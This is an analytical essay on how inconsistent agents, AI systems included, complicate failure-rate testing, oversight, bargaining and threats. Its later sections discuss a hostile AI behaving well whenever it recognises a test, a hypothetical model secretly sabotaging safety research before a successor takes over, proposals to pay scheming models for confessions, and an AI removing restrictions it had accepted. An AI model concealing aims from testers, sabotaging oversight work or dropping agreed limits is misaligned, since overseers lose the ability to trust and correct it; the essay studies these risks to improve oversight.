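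Low frequencies are hard to measure, however. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule, from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, to surgeons who might otherwise call a technique safe because it has not yet harmed anyone. For an agent with 3,000 clean trials, the bound is about one failure in a thousand uses, so the agent could still fail up to about 1,000 times in a million uses.

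Some industries need much lower failure rates. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To confirm that rate by the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a catastrophic error. Aviation and nuclear engineers also model how a system can fail, which is easier if it fails in the same ways each time.

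Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the agent came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce an unwanted answer, instead of only recording whether it did so in a single attempt. They plotted the probabilities for the ten riskiest queries in a small test set on a scale where statistical theory predicts that extreme values will fall roughly on a straight line. They extended the line to estimate the risk in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

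*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in real use. Before release, researchers used the new model to replay past users' conversations and took the rate of each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. In a study of GPT-5.4, for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. The rates of a chatbot's faults therefore seem steady enough for planning, at least for faults common enough to count.

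Rarer faults can escape even very large tests. On its alignment blog, OpenAI calculates that a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. A behaviour with a third of that rate would occur about 10,000 times in a billion conversations.

### When tests and uses differ

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as the later uses. Context-dependence can break the second condition. Suppose a grid controller passes 3,000 trials, all in ordinary weather, but during storms it puts protecting equipment first and makes the wrong choice about hospitals half the time. If 1% of its real decisions occur in storms, it will fail 5,000 times in a million, five times the 1,000 that the bound allows. Another 27,000 clean trials in ordinary weather would lower the bound to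 100 failures in a million without changing the true rate.

Testers can estimate the average failure rate accurately by sampling their trials from real use, but they may still miss the storms. If only one decision in 10,000 occurs in a storm, 3,000 randomly chosen trials have a 74% chance of including none. The bound would still hold, because the average failure rate is low. But the failures would happen at the same time, in every region the storm hit and on every grid that used the same controller. Insurers have the same problem with earthquakes, which can destroy thousands of houses at once even if the average house is very safe.

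A change of context can be as small as a change of wording. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service tasks and on research tasks that required browsing the web and handling files. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats. Many did worse when they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, although the newest models generally handled rewording somewhat better.

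Testing methods can correct for known differences between tests and real tasks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends its statistical guarantees to cases where the two come from different distributions, if the difference is known. If storms made up 5% of the tests but 1% of real decisions, testers could give the storm results less weight. Reweighting would not help if the tests included no storms. Jones and colleagues assume that their test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they note that data from a beta test would not correct for changes over time.

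Replaying real conversations makes tests more realistic, but people had those conversations with earlier systems, and a new system may do new kinds of work. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI said that its existing evaluations had not captured unwanted behavior by a model designed to work alone for very long periods.

### Faults a reviewer can learn

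Overseers can often manage an agent that fails if they learn where it fails. Suppose two agents each get about 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong. Agent A fails only the 100 tasks that involve converting currencies, while agent B has a 10% chance of failing each task. A reviewer has time to check 100 answers. With agent A, the reviewer soon notices the pattern, checks the currency tasks and catches every error. Agent B's errors have no pattern, so checking 100 answers catches only about ten of them.

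An average success rate does not distinguish the two agents, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, but their measure of consistency does. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.64. The researchers ran each task five times and found low consistency in all the models, even with random sampling turned off where the models allowed it. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Across runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions but in different orders, which makes it harder for an auditor to check that they followed a procedure.

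Scattered faults are also harder to fix. Suppose one system has a single fault that appears in 1% of sessions, and another has 10,000 faults that each appear in one session in a million. Both fail 1% of the time. Developers run 1,000 sessions with each system and repair every fault they see. They will almost certainly find the first system's only fault, and its failure rate will drop to zero. With the second system they will see about ten failures, all different, and repairing them will reduce the failure rate from 1% to 0.999%.

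Developers most need to know the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure they haven't seen before, which Li and colleagues estimate. The statistician I. J. Good's simple 1953 estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If ten kinds are each seen once in 1,000 sessions of the system with 10,000 faults, the estimate is 1%, which is about right. For the system with one fault, the estimate is 0, because developers will have seen that fault about ten times. Developers who keep testing until the estimate is low enough may stop when it happens to be too low, so Li and colleagues devised an upper bound that remains valid whenever developers stop. They showed that no useful bound of this kind can depend on the number of tests alone, because there may always be many more faults that are each very rare.

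Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system whose failures people can foresee to one that fails less often but unpredictably. Whether they are right depends on whether anyone can act on the forecast. Agent A, which fails predictably on 10% of tasks, is safer than an agent that fails unpredictably on 1% if a reviewer catches all of A's errors. Without a reviewer, A makes ten times as many errors.

An erratic agent would be easier to oversee if it could flag the answers that were likely to be wrong, because a reviewer could check those first. Recent models estimate their overall success rate more accurately. They also distinguish their successes from their failures better on customer-service tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues found no clear improvement on research tasks, and some of the newest models did worse.

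### Can several attempts cancel the errors?

Repeating a task exposes scattered faults better than consistent ones. If agent B does the same task twice and gives two different answers, the reviewer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer. Agent A would give the same wrong answer both times. Majority voting can also correct scattered faults. Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question three times, each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. Exactly two answers will be wrong 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three 0.1% of the time, so the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. With five answers, this falls to about 0.9%.

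Voting works this well only if the chance of error is spread evenly over the questions. If the agent always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, it will still get them wrong after a thousand votes. If it has a 60% chance of being wrong on a particular yes-or-no question, taking the majority of three answers raises that to 65%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that as one model votes more times, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. Voting removes run-to-run variance and makes the remaining errors more consistent.

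Using several different models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. The tendency was stronger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, where N is the number of voters, p is the probability that each is right, and ρ is the average correlation between them. As N grows, the variance shrinks towards p(1 − p)ρ, which is zero if the voters are independent but positive if they tend to make the same mistakes.

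In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effect by having nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). The majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

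The same thing happens where answers are easier to check. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). No vote among those models could be right more than 94.8% of the time, because a vote can only choose an answer that some model gave. Votes often fall well short of this limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

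Voting doesn't remove shared errors because they are consistent, like agent A's. It still works well against an erratic agent's random errors, as long as the attempts have no lasting effects. An agent can write an essay three times and keep the best version, but making a bank transfer three times moves the money three times. Hägele and colleagues call voting impractical for agents that act in the world, because they usually can't return to the starting point.

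Operators could instead have three copies vote on each step before one of them carries it out. The copies would have to judge the step without seeing its result, and a long task would need hundreds of votes. If the majority approved an irreversible mistake, every later vote would start from the damaged situation.

### Hidden aims and visible faults

The best argument that a coherent agent is harder to oversee is that it can hide hostile aims during tests. An agent with such aims has a reason to behave well whenever people are deciding how far to trust it, and coherence lets it do so every time. An erratic agent cannot hide its faults as reliably. If it fails 1% of the time, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure.

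Suppose overseers are 90% confident that an agent is sound. They give a 5% chance that it is erratic and fails 1% of trials, and a 5% chance that it is hostile and will pass every test. After 300 clean trials, the probability that it is erratic falls to 0.3%. The probability that it is hostile rises slightly, to 5.2%, because a hostile agent was as likely as a sound one to pass. Further clean trials would almost rule out an erratic agent but would never change the odds between a hostile agent and a sound one. The 3/n bound does not apply to a hostile agent, because it deliberately behaves differently in trials and in use.

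Better tests can reduce this advantage. OpenAI reports that replaying real conversations lowered the risk that models could tell they were being tested. But overseers usually cannot give an agent real power over an arsenal or a national grid just to see what it would do. If a hostile agent is waiting for that power, even a realistic test may give it no reason to act.

An erratic agent doesn't hide its failures, but this helps its overseers less when the failures are rare. An agent that fails once in a million decisions has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 trials, and if it controls something important enough, one failure may be a disaster. A context-dependent agent can also pass tests without trying to deceive anyone, because the tests don't include the situations in which its goals change. Its overseers are still better off than those of a hostile agent. It doesn't save its bad behaviour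 for situations they haven't tested, so they can expect to find more of it as they test more situations. A hostile agent will behave well in any situation that it recognises as a test.

Concealment also demands a lot of coherence, because the agent must keep the same hidden aim, and the same judgement about when to act on it, across tasks, over long periods and in every copy. The models in the previous section contradict themselves on closely matched choices and succeed at many tasks only some of the time, so an equally inconsistent hostile model would probably reveal its aim eventually. Overseers who saw random misbehaviour every day might still dismiss the revealing incident as another glitch. If models become more consistent, both revealing slips and random misbehaviour should become rarer, and a model's good behaviour in tests will be weaker evidence about its aims.

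### Which kinds of incoherence cause the trouble?

Cyclic preferences need not hinder prediction or oversight. The academic with three contracts makes the same choice every time she faces the same pair, so anyone who knows the loop in her preferences and the order of the offers can predict which contract she will end up with. A reviewer who finds the loop can rely on it being there next time.

Temporal inconsistency like the saver's does little to hinder prediction if observers know its pattern. But it makes a single approval less effective as oversight, because the agent may want something else after it passes inspection. Inspectors can deal with this by repeating the inspection.

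When an agent behaves differently from run to run, its individual actions are harder to predict, but their frequencies are not. The variation also makes oversight harder, because reviewers cannot learn where the next error will be. Running the agent several times and voting among the results makes the problem manageable when the agent drafts documents, but it remains serious when individual actions cannot be undone.

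Context-dependence and internal division can make an agent harder to predict and oversee, because what people learn about it in one setting, or under one faction, may not hold in the next. The difficulty is smaller when observers can identify what causes the change. A diner who always orders the first dish on the menu has no stable taste in food, but a waiter who knows the habit can predict every order. A cabinet that switches between war and talks is fairly predictable if foreign governments can see which minister is in charge, and much less so if they find out only after the minister's instructions have gone out.

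## Can an incoherent agent keep a bargain?

People who cannot predict an agent may still be able to make an agreement with it. If a cabinet wavers between war and talks, a neighbouring state could offer it trade in return for a promise to keep talking, and would then have less need to know which minister will be in charge next month. The offer only makes sense if the cabinet can make a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect it to carry out.

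### What a bargain needs

To make and keep a bargain, an agent must want something the other side can supply, and keep wanting it until it is delivered. Someone must be able to speak for the whole agent, so that a promise made now binds whoever acts for it later. The agent must also still be willing to do what it promised when the time comes, which is often after the other side has done its part.

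Cyclic preferences make an agent hard to satisfy. Whichever of the three contracts the dean gives the academic, she would rather have one of the others, so the dean can never be sure the matter is settled. A bargain with her can still last if it removes the alternatives, for example if the university fills the other two posts so that she has nothing to swap hers for.

Internal division can leave an agent with nobody who can make commitments for it. Suppose the foreign minister in the divided cabinet signs an agreement to hold talks. The other two ministers prefer a blockade, so they can vote the agreement down. An agreement to settle for a blockade could be voted down too, because two ministers prefer a strike to a blockade. Other governments can rely on the signature only if some rule stops the cabinet from reopening the question. Context-dependence causes a similar problem in AI systems,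 because a copy that agrees to something in one conversation may have no influence over what other copies do.

Temporal inconsistency makes an agent unwilling to keep its bargain. Run-to-run variance is a milder problem because the agent may still intend to keep the bargain, but it will sometimes fail by chance, and its partner may mistake the failure for betrayal.

Coherent agents break promises too. A coherent state that is growing stronger will respect a border treaty only until it can gain by breaking it, unless it values keeping its word. But its partner can estimate when that will be and make a breach less advantageous beforehand. An incoherent agent may break a treaty that still serves it well.

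### A sincere promise and a later refusal

Suppose an agent gives full weight to whatever happens today and half weight to everything later, whether it comes tomorrow or next year. A partner asks it to do a job tomorrow that will cost it 6, for a reward of 10 the day after. The agent's view of the job changes overnight:

| | Cost of the job | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen today | −3 | +5 | +2 |
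| Seen tomorrow | −6 | +5 | −1 |

Today the effort and the reward both lie in the future, so the agent halves the weight of both and agrees. Tomorrow the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the reward is still a day away, so the agent refuses. It agreed sincerely and has learned nothing new about the job since.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that people who reconsider their plans will generally depart from the plan that once looked best, even if everything turns out as they expected. This happens because the weight they give an event depends on how far off it is. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason is as good in June as in August. But if they also care more about the champagne simply because the day is near, their priorities will shift as it approaches.

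An agent will stick to its plans through this shift only if it discounts the future at a constant rate, which Strotz called the harmony case. An agent that takes off 10% for each day of delay values the same job at 2.7 today and at 3 tomorrow (−6 + 9). Both values are positive, so it will agree to the job and then do it. The hyperbolic curve that fitted GPT-4o's choices has no constant rate, so a system that followed it through a long task could make sincere promises and then break them.

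Economists call such reversals dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) points out that they occur in choices about risk as well as delay, because people may plan which risks to accept and then change their minds as events unfold. A government might sincerely promise to halt an operation after its first losses, then decide to gamble on winning once those losses occur.

An agent that doesn't notice its inconsistency becomes what Strotz called a spendthrift. One that does notice can limit its promises to what it will still want to do later. It can also bind itself, as in the lines from the *Odyssey* that open Strotz's paper, where Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. The agent in the example could give a friend a deposit of 2, to keep if the agent refuses the job. Tomorrow, the agent would lose 2 by refusing and only 1 by doing the job, so it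 would do the job. Any immediate penalty above 1 would be enough, but a penalty that fell a day later would have to exceed 2, because the agent would halve that as well.

The partner could also solve the problem by paying sooner, without binding the agent in advance. If payment arrives on the day of the job, any amount above 6 is enough. At 7, the agent values the deal at +0.5 today and +1 tomorrow, so it agrees and then performs. If payment comes a day later, the partner must offer more than 12, about twice as much.

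When payment on delivery is impossible, somebody has to be able to hold the agent to its word. Odysseus's crew were willing to ignore his later orders and strong enough to restrain him. Powerful agents often have nobody like that. A head of state may be able to dismiss the officials who enforce earlier promises, and an AI system that controls its own software could remove a restriction it had accepted. The agents whose broken promises would do the most harm are therefore the hardest to bind. Binding can also hold an agent to a plan that it has since found good reason to abandon.

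### When a slip looks like betrayal

Partners who deal with each other repeatedly can enforce a bargain without outside help by rewarding good conduct and punishing bad. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport won a tournament of 14 computer strategies with tit-for-tat in 1980.

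Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes will cooperate forever and average 3 points a round. If one of them, Ann, defects by accident, Bob retaliates in the next round, while Ann copies his last move and cooperates. Then Ann retaliates and Bob cooperates. They keep taking turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 points because their scores alternate between 5 and 0. Another accident may restore cooperation, but it is equally likely to lead to mutual defection, which lasts until one of them cooperates by accident and the alternating punishments resume.

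Any slip ends a spell of cooperation, alternation or mutual defection, so all three last equally long on average. Every second spell is alternation, and the others are split equally between cooperation and mutual defection. In the long run, the players therefore spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter both defecting. Each gets an average of 2.25 (3 × ¼ + 2.5 × ½ + 1 × ¼), the same as if both had chosen by tossing coins.

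Making slips rarer delays the decline but does not change the long-run average payoff. If each player slips in 1% of rounds, a spell of cooperation lasts about 50 rounds. If only Ann slips, the spells last twice as long, but she and Bob still average 2.25 in the long run. One unreliable agent can thus ruin a relationship with a perfectly reliable partner, even though both want to cooperate.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three remedies using tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis. One is generosity, which means letting some defections go unpunished. In 1985, Per Molander analysed how generous a player can be without inviting exploitation. With the payoffs above, Ann gains 2 in the round when she deliberately defects and loses 3 in the next if Bob retaliates. If Bob forgives a fraction g of defections, Ann's expected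 loss is 3(1 − g). This is less than 2 when g exceeds one third, so Ann can then gain by exploiting Bob's generosity.

Forgiving a third of defections works very well when mistakes are rare. If both players do this and each slips in 1% of rounds, they average about 2.97. The average falls to 2.74 when they slip in 10% of rounds and 2.56 at 20%. A generous player can therefore cope with an occasionally erratic partner, but loses much of the gain when the partner is erratic most days.

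Another remedy is contrition. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without defecting in return, so cooperation resumes after two bad rounds. Wu and Axelrod found generous tit-for-tat highly effective among players who had not adapted to errors, and contrite tit-for-tat even better among players who had adapted. Their third strategy, Pavlov, switches its move whenever the last payoff was low. After an accidental defection, two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation. But Pavlov cooperates every other round against someone who always defects, so the defector averages 3 points a round, as much as mutual cooperation would have earned.

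Contrition requires more of the agent that makes the mistakes. Ann has to remember what she meant to do and recognise that she did something else. An agent whose aims change with the setting may have no fixed intention to compare its action with, and an AI system may start the next session with no record of the last. Generosity doesn't require the erratic agent to recognise its mistakes, so it is the more practical remedy for dealing with incoherent agents. The other player must sometimes accept a loss of 3, which is tolerable in a game of many small rounds. Forgiving a third of defections is not tolerable when a defection is a nuclear launch.

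### Paying a misaligned AI system

AI safety researchers have discussed for some time whether developers should offer bargains to misaligned AI systems, whose aims differ from those their developers intended. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris argued for doing so in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025). A schemer is a system that pretends to share its developers' aims while working towards its own. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to contain such systems.

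They imagine a model called CoCo-Q working inside an AI company in March 2028. It would like to seize power but knows that it would fail. It mostly follows instructions but secretly sabotages safety research that nobody can check, and it is never caught. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over. CoCo-Q gains from this only if CoCo-R happens to share its goals or chooses to reward it, and it cannot negotiate with a system that does not exist yet. CoCo-Q might have done better by offering to reveal how it was misaligned, stop its sabotage and point out security holes if the company donated to a foundation that would act in CoCo-Q's interests.

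Stastny and his co-authors think a deal is most useful with a system that acts strategically and has consistently sabotaged safety work. Developers must be able to teach the system about the deal in a way that makes it stick to the terms. The system should be unlikely to take over, or to build a successor that would do so on its behalf. It also needs some trust that its developers did not make up the whole offer, and its wants must take fairly few resources to satisfy. LessWrong's *Dealmaking (AI)* adds that the system should believe people could detect a breach.

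These conditions limit when a deal is possible. A coherent system that has a good chance of winning control, and a use for every extra resource, would ignore the offer. Coherence therefore makes an agent easier to bargain with mainly while it is too weak to take what it wants by force.

The proposal also acknowledges that some systems would agree to a deal and then fail to deliver. In a new context, a system might be unable to convince itself that it had made an agreement. It might scheme under one persona (a character the model adopts) and chase short-term rewards under another. Or it might accept for no particular reason, having never sabotaged anything. The Redwood Research post suggests paying only systems that turn out to have been scheming and able to help. To carry a deal into other contexts, the system could write a summary for developers to place at the start of later prompts. Developers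 could also train the system on documents about the agreement, which the post says is probably the best option.

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic published a test of whether a deal could stop Claude 3 Opus from deceiving experimenters about tasks it objected to. They gave it a way to object openly, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the money. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take the model's objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The model may have responded to having a permitted way to object, in which case the test is weak evidence that payment can secure a model's cooperation. Each run also decided separately, so the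 runs that accepted the deal did not commit the others to it.

### Can people keep their side?

An AI system has its own reasons to doubt human promises. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states can fight wars that leave both sides worse off, either because each gains by misrepresenting its private information or because one cannot commit to keeping a settlement. The Redwood Research post applies both problems to AI. A system that reveals its misalignment during negotiations gives its developers information they could use against it. It also cannot sue them if they don't pay, because the law does not treat it as a person.

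Alexa Pan of Redwood Research describes the obstacles on the human side in more detail in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (21 April 2026). Developers can plant false beliefs in a model by training it on invented documents, so the model may doubt that an offer is real. Even a system that sees money arrive in its account may expect somebody to confiscate it later. An outside research group cannot promise computing power or changes to training that only the developer controls, and nobody alive can commit future generations to hand over a share of their resources. Humanity is also a divided agent with a changing membership, and it struggles to provide someone who can commit on its behalf or successors who will keep the commitment.

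People can make up for some of a system's doubt that they will pay by offering more. If the system would accept a guaranteed payment of 10 but thinks there is only a 20% chance that people will pay, they must offer 50. This works only up to a point, because an extremely generous offer is itself hard to believe.

Pan would rather avoid the problem by offering payments that the system can check immediately and nobody can take back. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes some early payment, but would keep most of the money in escrow until better tools can show whether the system kept its word. Escrow gives a patient schemer a continuing reason to behave, but for the agent in the earlier example it would double the price of a job that costs 6. The Redwood Research post acknowledges that delayed judgement does not suit a system that strongly prefers to use its resources now. Payment on delivery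 suits an incoherent system better, if people can tell whether it has delivered.

### What can an inconsistent system sell?

Transformer asks whether a person who makes a deal with one chat instance, a single running copy of a model, has dealt with more than a fragment. Pan answers that this matters less than it seems, because incoherence does not block all deals. On this view, a system qualifies for some kind of deal if it behaves better when people offer one than when they don't, and if it responds to whether they keep their promises. Ants fail the second test because they will follow honey again even after someone has taken it away. A language model that agrees to something in one conversation and forgets it in the next can still complete a trade within the first.

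How much coherence a deal requires therefore depends on what people want to buy. Pan grades three goods, with admittedly tentative guesses about how valuable each would be:

| What people buy | How much of the system must keep the bargain | Pan's estimate of value |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment | One instance, in a single exchange | Medium |
| Useful work | Possibly many instances, in many contexts | Medium to high |
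| A promise not to take over | Nearly all instances in high-stakes settings, for a long time | Low to medium |

If each copy of a system independently has a 5% chance of accepting an offer to reveal a sabotaged piece of code, developers who ask 100 copies have a 99.4% chance that at least one will accept. If each copy is 99.9% likely to keep a promise, again independently, the chance that all of 10,000 copies keep it is about 0.005%. Variation between runs therefore makes it easier to get one confession but harder to get every copy to keep a promise. Copies of one model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the chance that they all keep the promise may be higher than this, but if it fails, many copies may break it at once.

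People can also often check evidence immediately, for example by testing whether the code is really sabotaged before they pay. This guards against an incoherent system's baseless confessions as well as a schemer's lies. However, Transformer warns that a bounty of $5,000 for each proof of past scheming might give a system a reason to scheme and keep the evidence.

Useful work is an intermediate case, since a system that works honestly only in some contexts still produces something. If people can recognise good work, they can keep it and throw away the rest. They often can't do this with safety research, whose quality may take years to judge. Pan suggests buying about a month of honest work from a schemer, then using it to train a replacement. A short contract leaves less time for values to drift, and people could renew it if the system still wanted the same things. Pan is more doubtful about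 very fragmented systems, whose drives training has fitted closely to particular tasks. The offer itself may be so unfamiliar to such a system that its work gets worse, and the system may care about nothing that outlasts the conversation.

Pan ranks a promise not to take over lowest because of the high risk that the system will break it. A promise that people could rely on would be worth far more, so the goods that would be most valuable if delivered do tend to need the most coherence. But coherence would remove only part of the risk. A consistent schemer can keep the promise in every copy and every month, yet it may take the payment, disclose one back door and keep another for later. Its buyers would need a way to verify restraint, and they currently have none that works over a long deployment.

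Evidence may deserve a higher grade than medium because if one copy exposes a back door that other copies built, developers can close it, withdraw the model and warn other companies. These steps would achieve much of what the promise was meant to secure, and only one copy would have to cooperate, for a few minutes. But the developers must be willing to act, and Pan notes that a statistical finding that a model has been holding back on safety research may not frighten anyone into acting.

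None of this helps much with a powerful system that doesn't seek control and has no secret to trade. If a grid controller protects hospitals on Monday and cuts them off on Tuesday, ordinary monitoring will show people what it did, so they don't need to bargain for evidence. They need every copy to refrain, every time, from a few irreversible acts. A takeover would probably require many copies to break their promise together, and a fragmented system might be too disorganised to manage that. But a single copy can cut power to a hospital, so such a system is least able to guarantee the restraint that people most need from it.

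## Does being thought irrational help or hurt in a confrontation?

An agent that cannot guarantee its own restraint is a poor partner, but it may frighten its opponents. Early in the nuclear age, some American strategists argued that a leader whom others think irrational can win concessions that a sane leader could not. Richard Nixon later called this the madman theory. He reportedly told his chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". Incoherence could give a powerful agent extra leverage if the theory is right, but if it is wrong, other people are more likely to fight such an agent than to give way to it.

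### Making a ruinous threat believable

A threat of nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the side that made it. In his lecture on blackmail, Ellsberg described this problem as a game in which the victim complies or resists, and the threatener accepts a refusal or punishes it. If punishing would leave the threatener worse off than accepting, a rational threatener will accept, and a victim who knows this will resist. Ellsberg described four ways around the problem. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. He added that Hitler made threats plausible by actually being irrational.

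When the threatened harm is large enough, a leader can coerce a victim by seeming only slightly mad. Suppose the victim would lose 10 by complying and 1,000 in a war. If the leader would attack a defiant victim with probability p, the victim loses 1,000p on average by resisting, so it should comply whenever p is above 1%. A leader who seems a little unstable may exceed that figure when one who seems perfectly sane would not. But if the victim would lose 300 by complying, the leader would have to seem more than 30% likely to start the war. McManus reports that Ellsberg thought unpredictability most useful against a target that would tolerate only a very small risk of war.

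The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) that it may be perfectly rational "to wish oneself not altogether rational". He treated rationality as a collection of separate abilities, such as receiving messages, controlling one's own assets and acting on consistent values, and argued that losing one of them can help in a conflict. For example, an old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, so people were less worth threatening because they could not lawfully pay. Schelling also observed that "irrationality" covers several conditions. Some, such as inconsistent values, random influences on a decision, and groups whose members want different things, correspond to kinds of incoherence, but faulty calculation and poor communication do not.

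In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling takes his best-known illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist supplies explosives to anarchists in London. The police know who he is but leave him alone because he carries explosives in his jacket and keeps a hand on the detonator. He is safe only because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. The chemist may be a fanatic, but nothing in the story makes him inconsistent, and his threat works because the police think he would respond the same way to any such attempt.

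Schelling thought real unpredictability could help a state deter small provocations. Most commitments are vague at the edges, so an opponent can test them with intrusions too small to justify a war, then slightly larger ones. A reputation for sometimes overreacting makes these tests riskier, an effect Schelling compared to occasional booby traps placed at random. But a coherent state could deliberately overreact at random, so the benefit doesn't require incoherence.

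Neither strategist recommended madness to his own government. Schelling thought the United States could not appear impetuous forever and should be able to arrange threats that did not depend on "guessing a president's temper". Ellsberg told McManus by email that he had meant his theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

### The promise inside a threat

Even a frightening threat gives people no reason to comply if they expect to be hurt either way. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also implies, as Schelling put it, "And if you stop I won't." In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, he argues that the suffering has to depend on what the victim does.

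The earlier example can include this promise. Let r be the probability that the threatener attacks even though the victim has complied. Resisting still costs 1,000p on average, but complying now costs 10 + 1,000r. The victim should comply only if p exceeds r by more than one percentage point:

| How the victim sees the threatener | Chance of attack if it resists (p) | Chance of attack if it complies (r) | Cost of resisting | Cost of complying | Better choice |
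|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 0.1% | 0% | 1 | 10 | Resist |
| Violent when defied | 5% | 0% | 50 | 10 | Comply |
| Violent at random | 5% | 5% | 50 | 60 | Resist |

A threatener who is violent at random frightens a defiant victim as much as one who is violent only when defied, but gains nothing by it because complying doesn't make the victim any safer. Schelling had run into this problem with his own children. He sometimes threatened vaguely that he would get angry if they misbehaved, but a child who pointed out that "Daddy's mad already" could ruin the effect.

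A promise of restraint is easier to believe when a state only wants its neighbour to stay behind a border than when it demands a retreat. Every quiet day gives the neighbour more evidence that staying put is safe, but a neighbour told to retreat a mile needs to know that a demand for a second mile won't follow. Schelling used the word compellence for threats meant to make an enemy act, and thought the promises that accompany them were hard to make credible in advance without a long record of keeping one's word. An erratic agent is unlikely to have such a record. Schelling also warned that an enemy who expects to be attacked whatever it does has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner.

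McManus bases her account of perceived madness on this need for a promise. She predicts that madness may help a leader if opponents think it is limited to particular issues or provocations, but will usually hurt if they think it extends to everything.

A leader who seems willing to accept any loss to get one province is in the best position. Opponents can be almost certain that the leader will carry out the threat, and they can give up the province without expecting to lose anything else. A leader who seems to lose control only when defied has some of the same advantage, since obedience still looks safe. But opponents can't be sure that defiance will provoke the leader, so some who would yield if war were certain will risk defiance.

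When a leader has extreme ambitions on every issue, opponents believe the leader's threats but not the promises. They may give way to gain time, but if they expect to fight eventually, they have reason to fight before the leader grows stronger. A leader who attacks according to mood is in an even weaker position, because compliance hardly affects the danger and more outbursts will probably follow.

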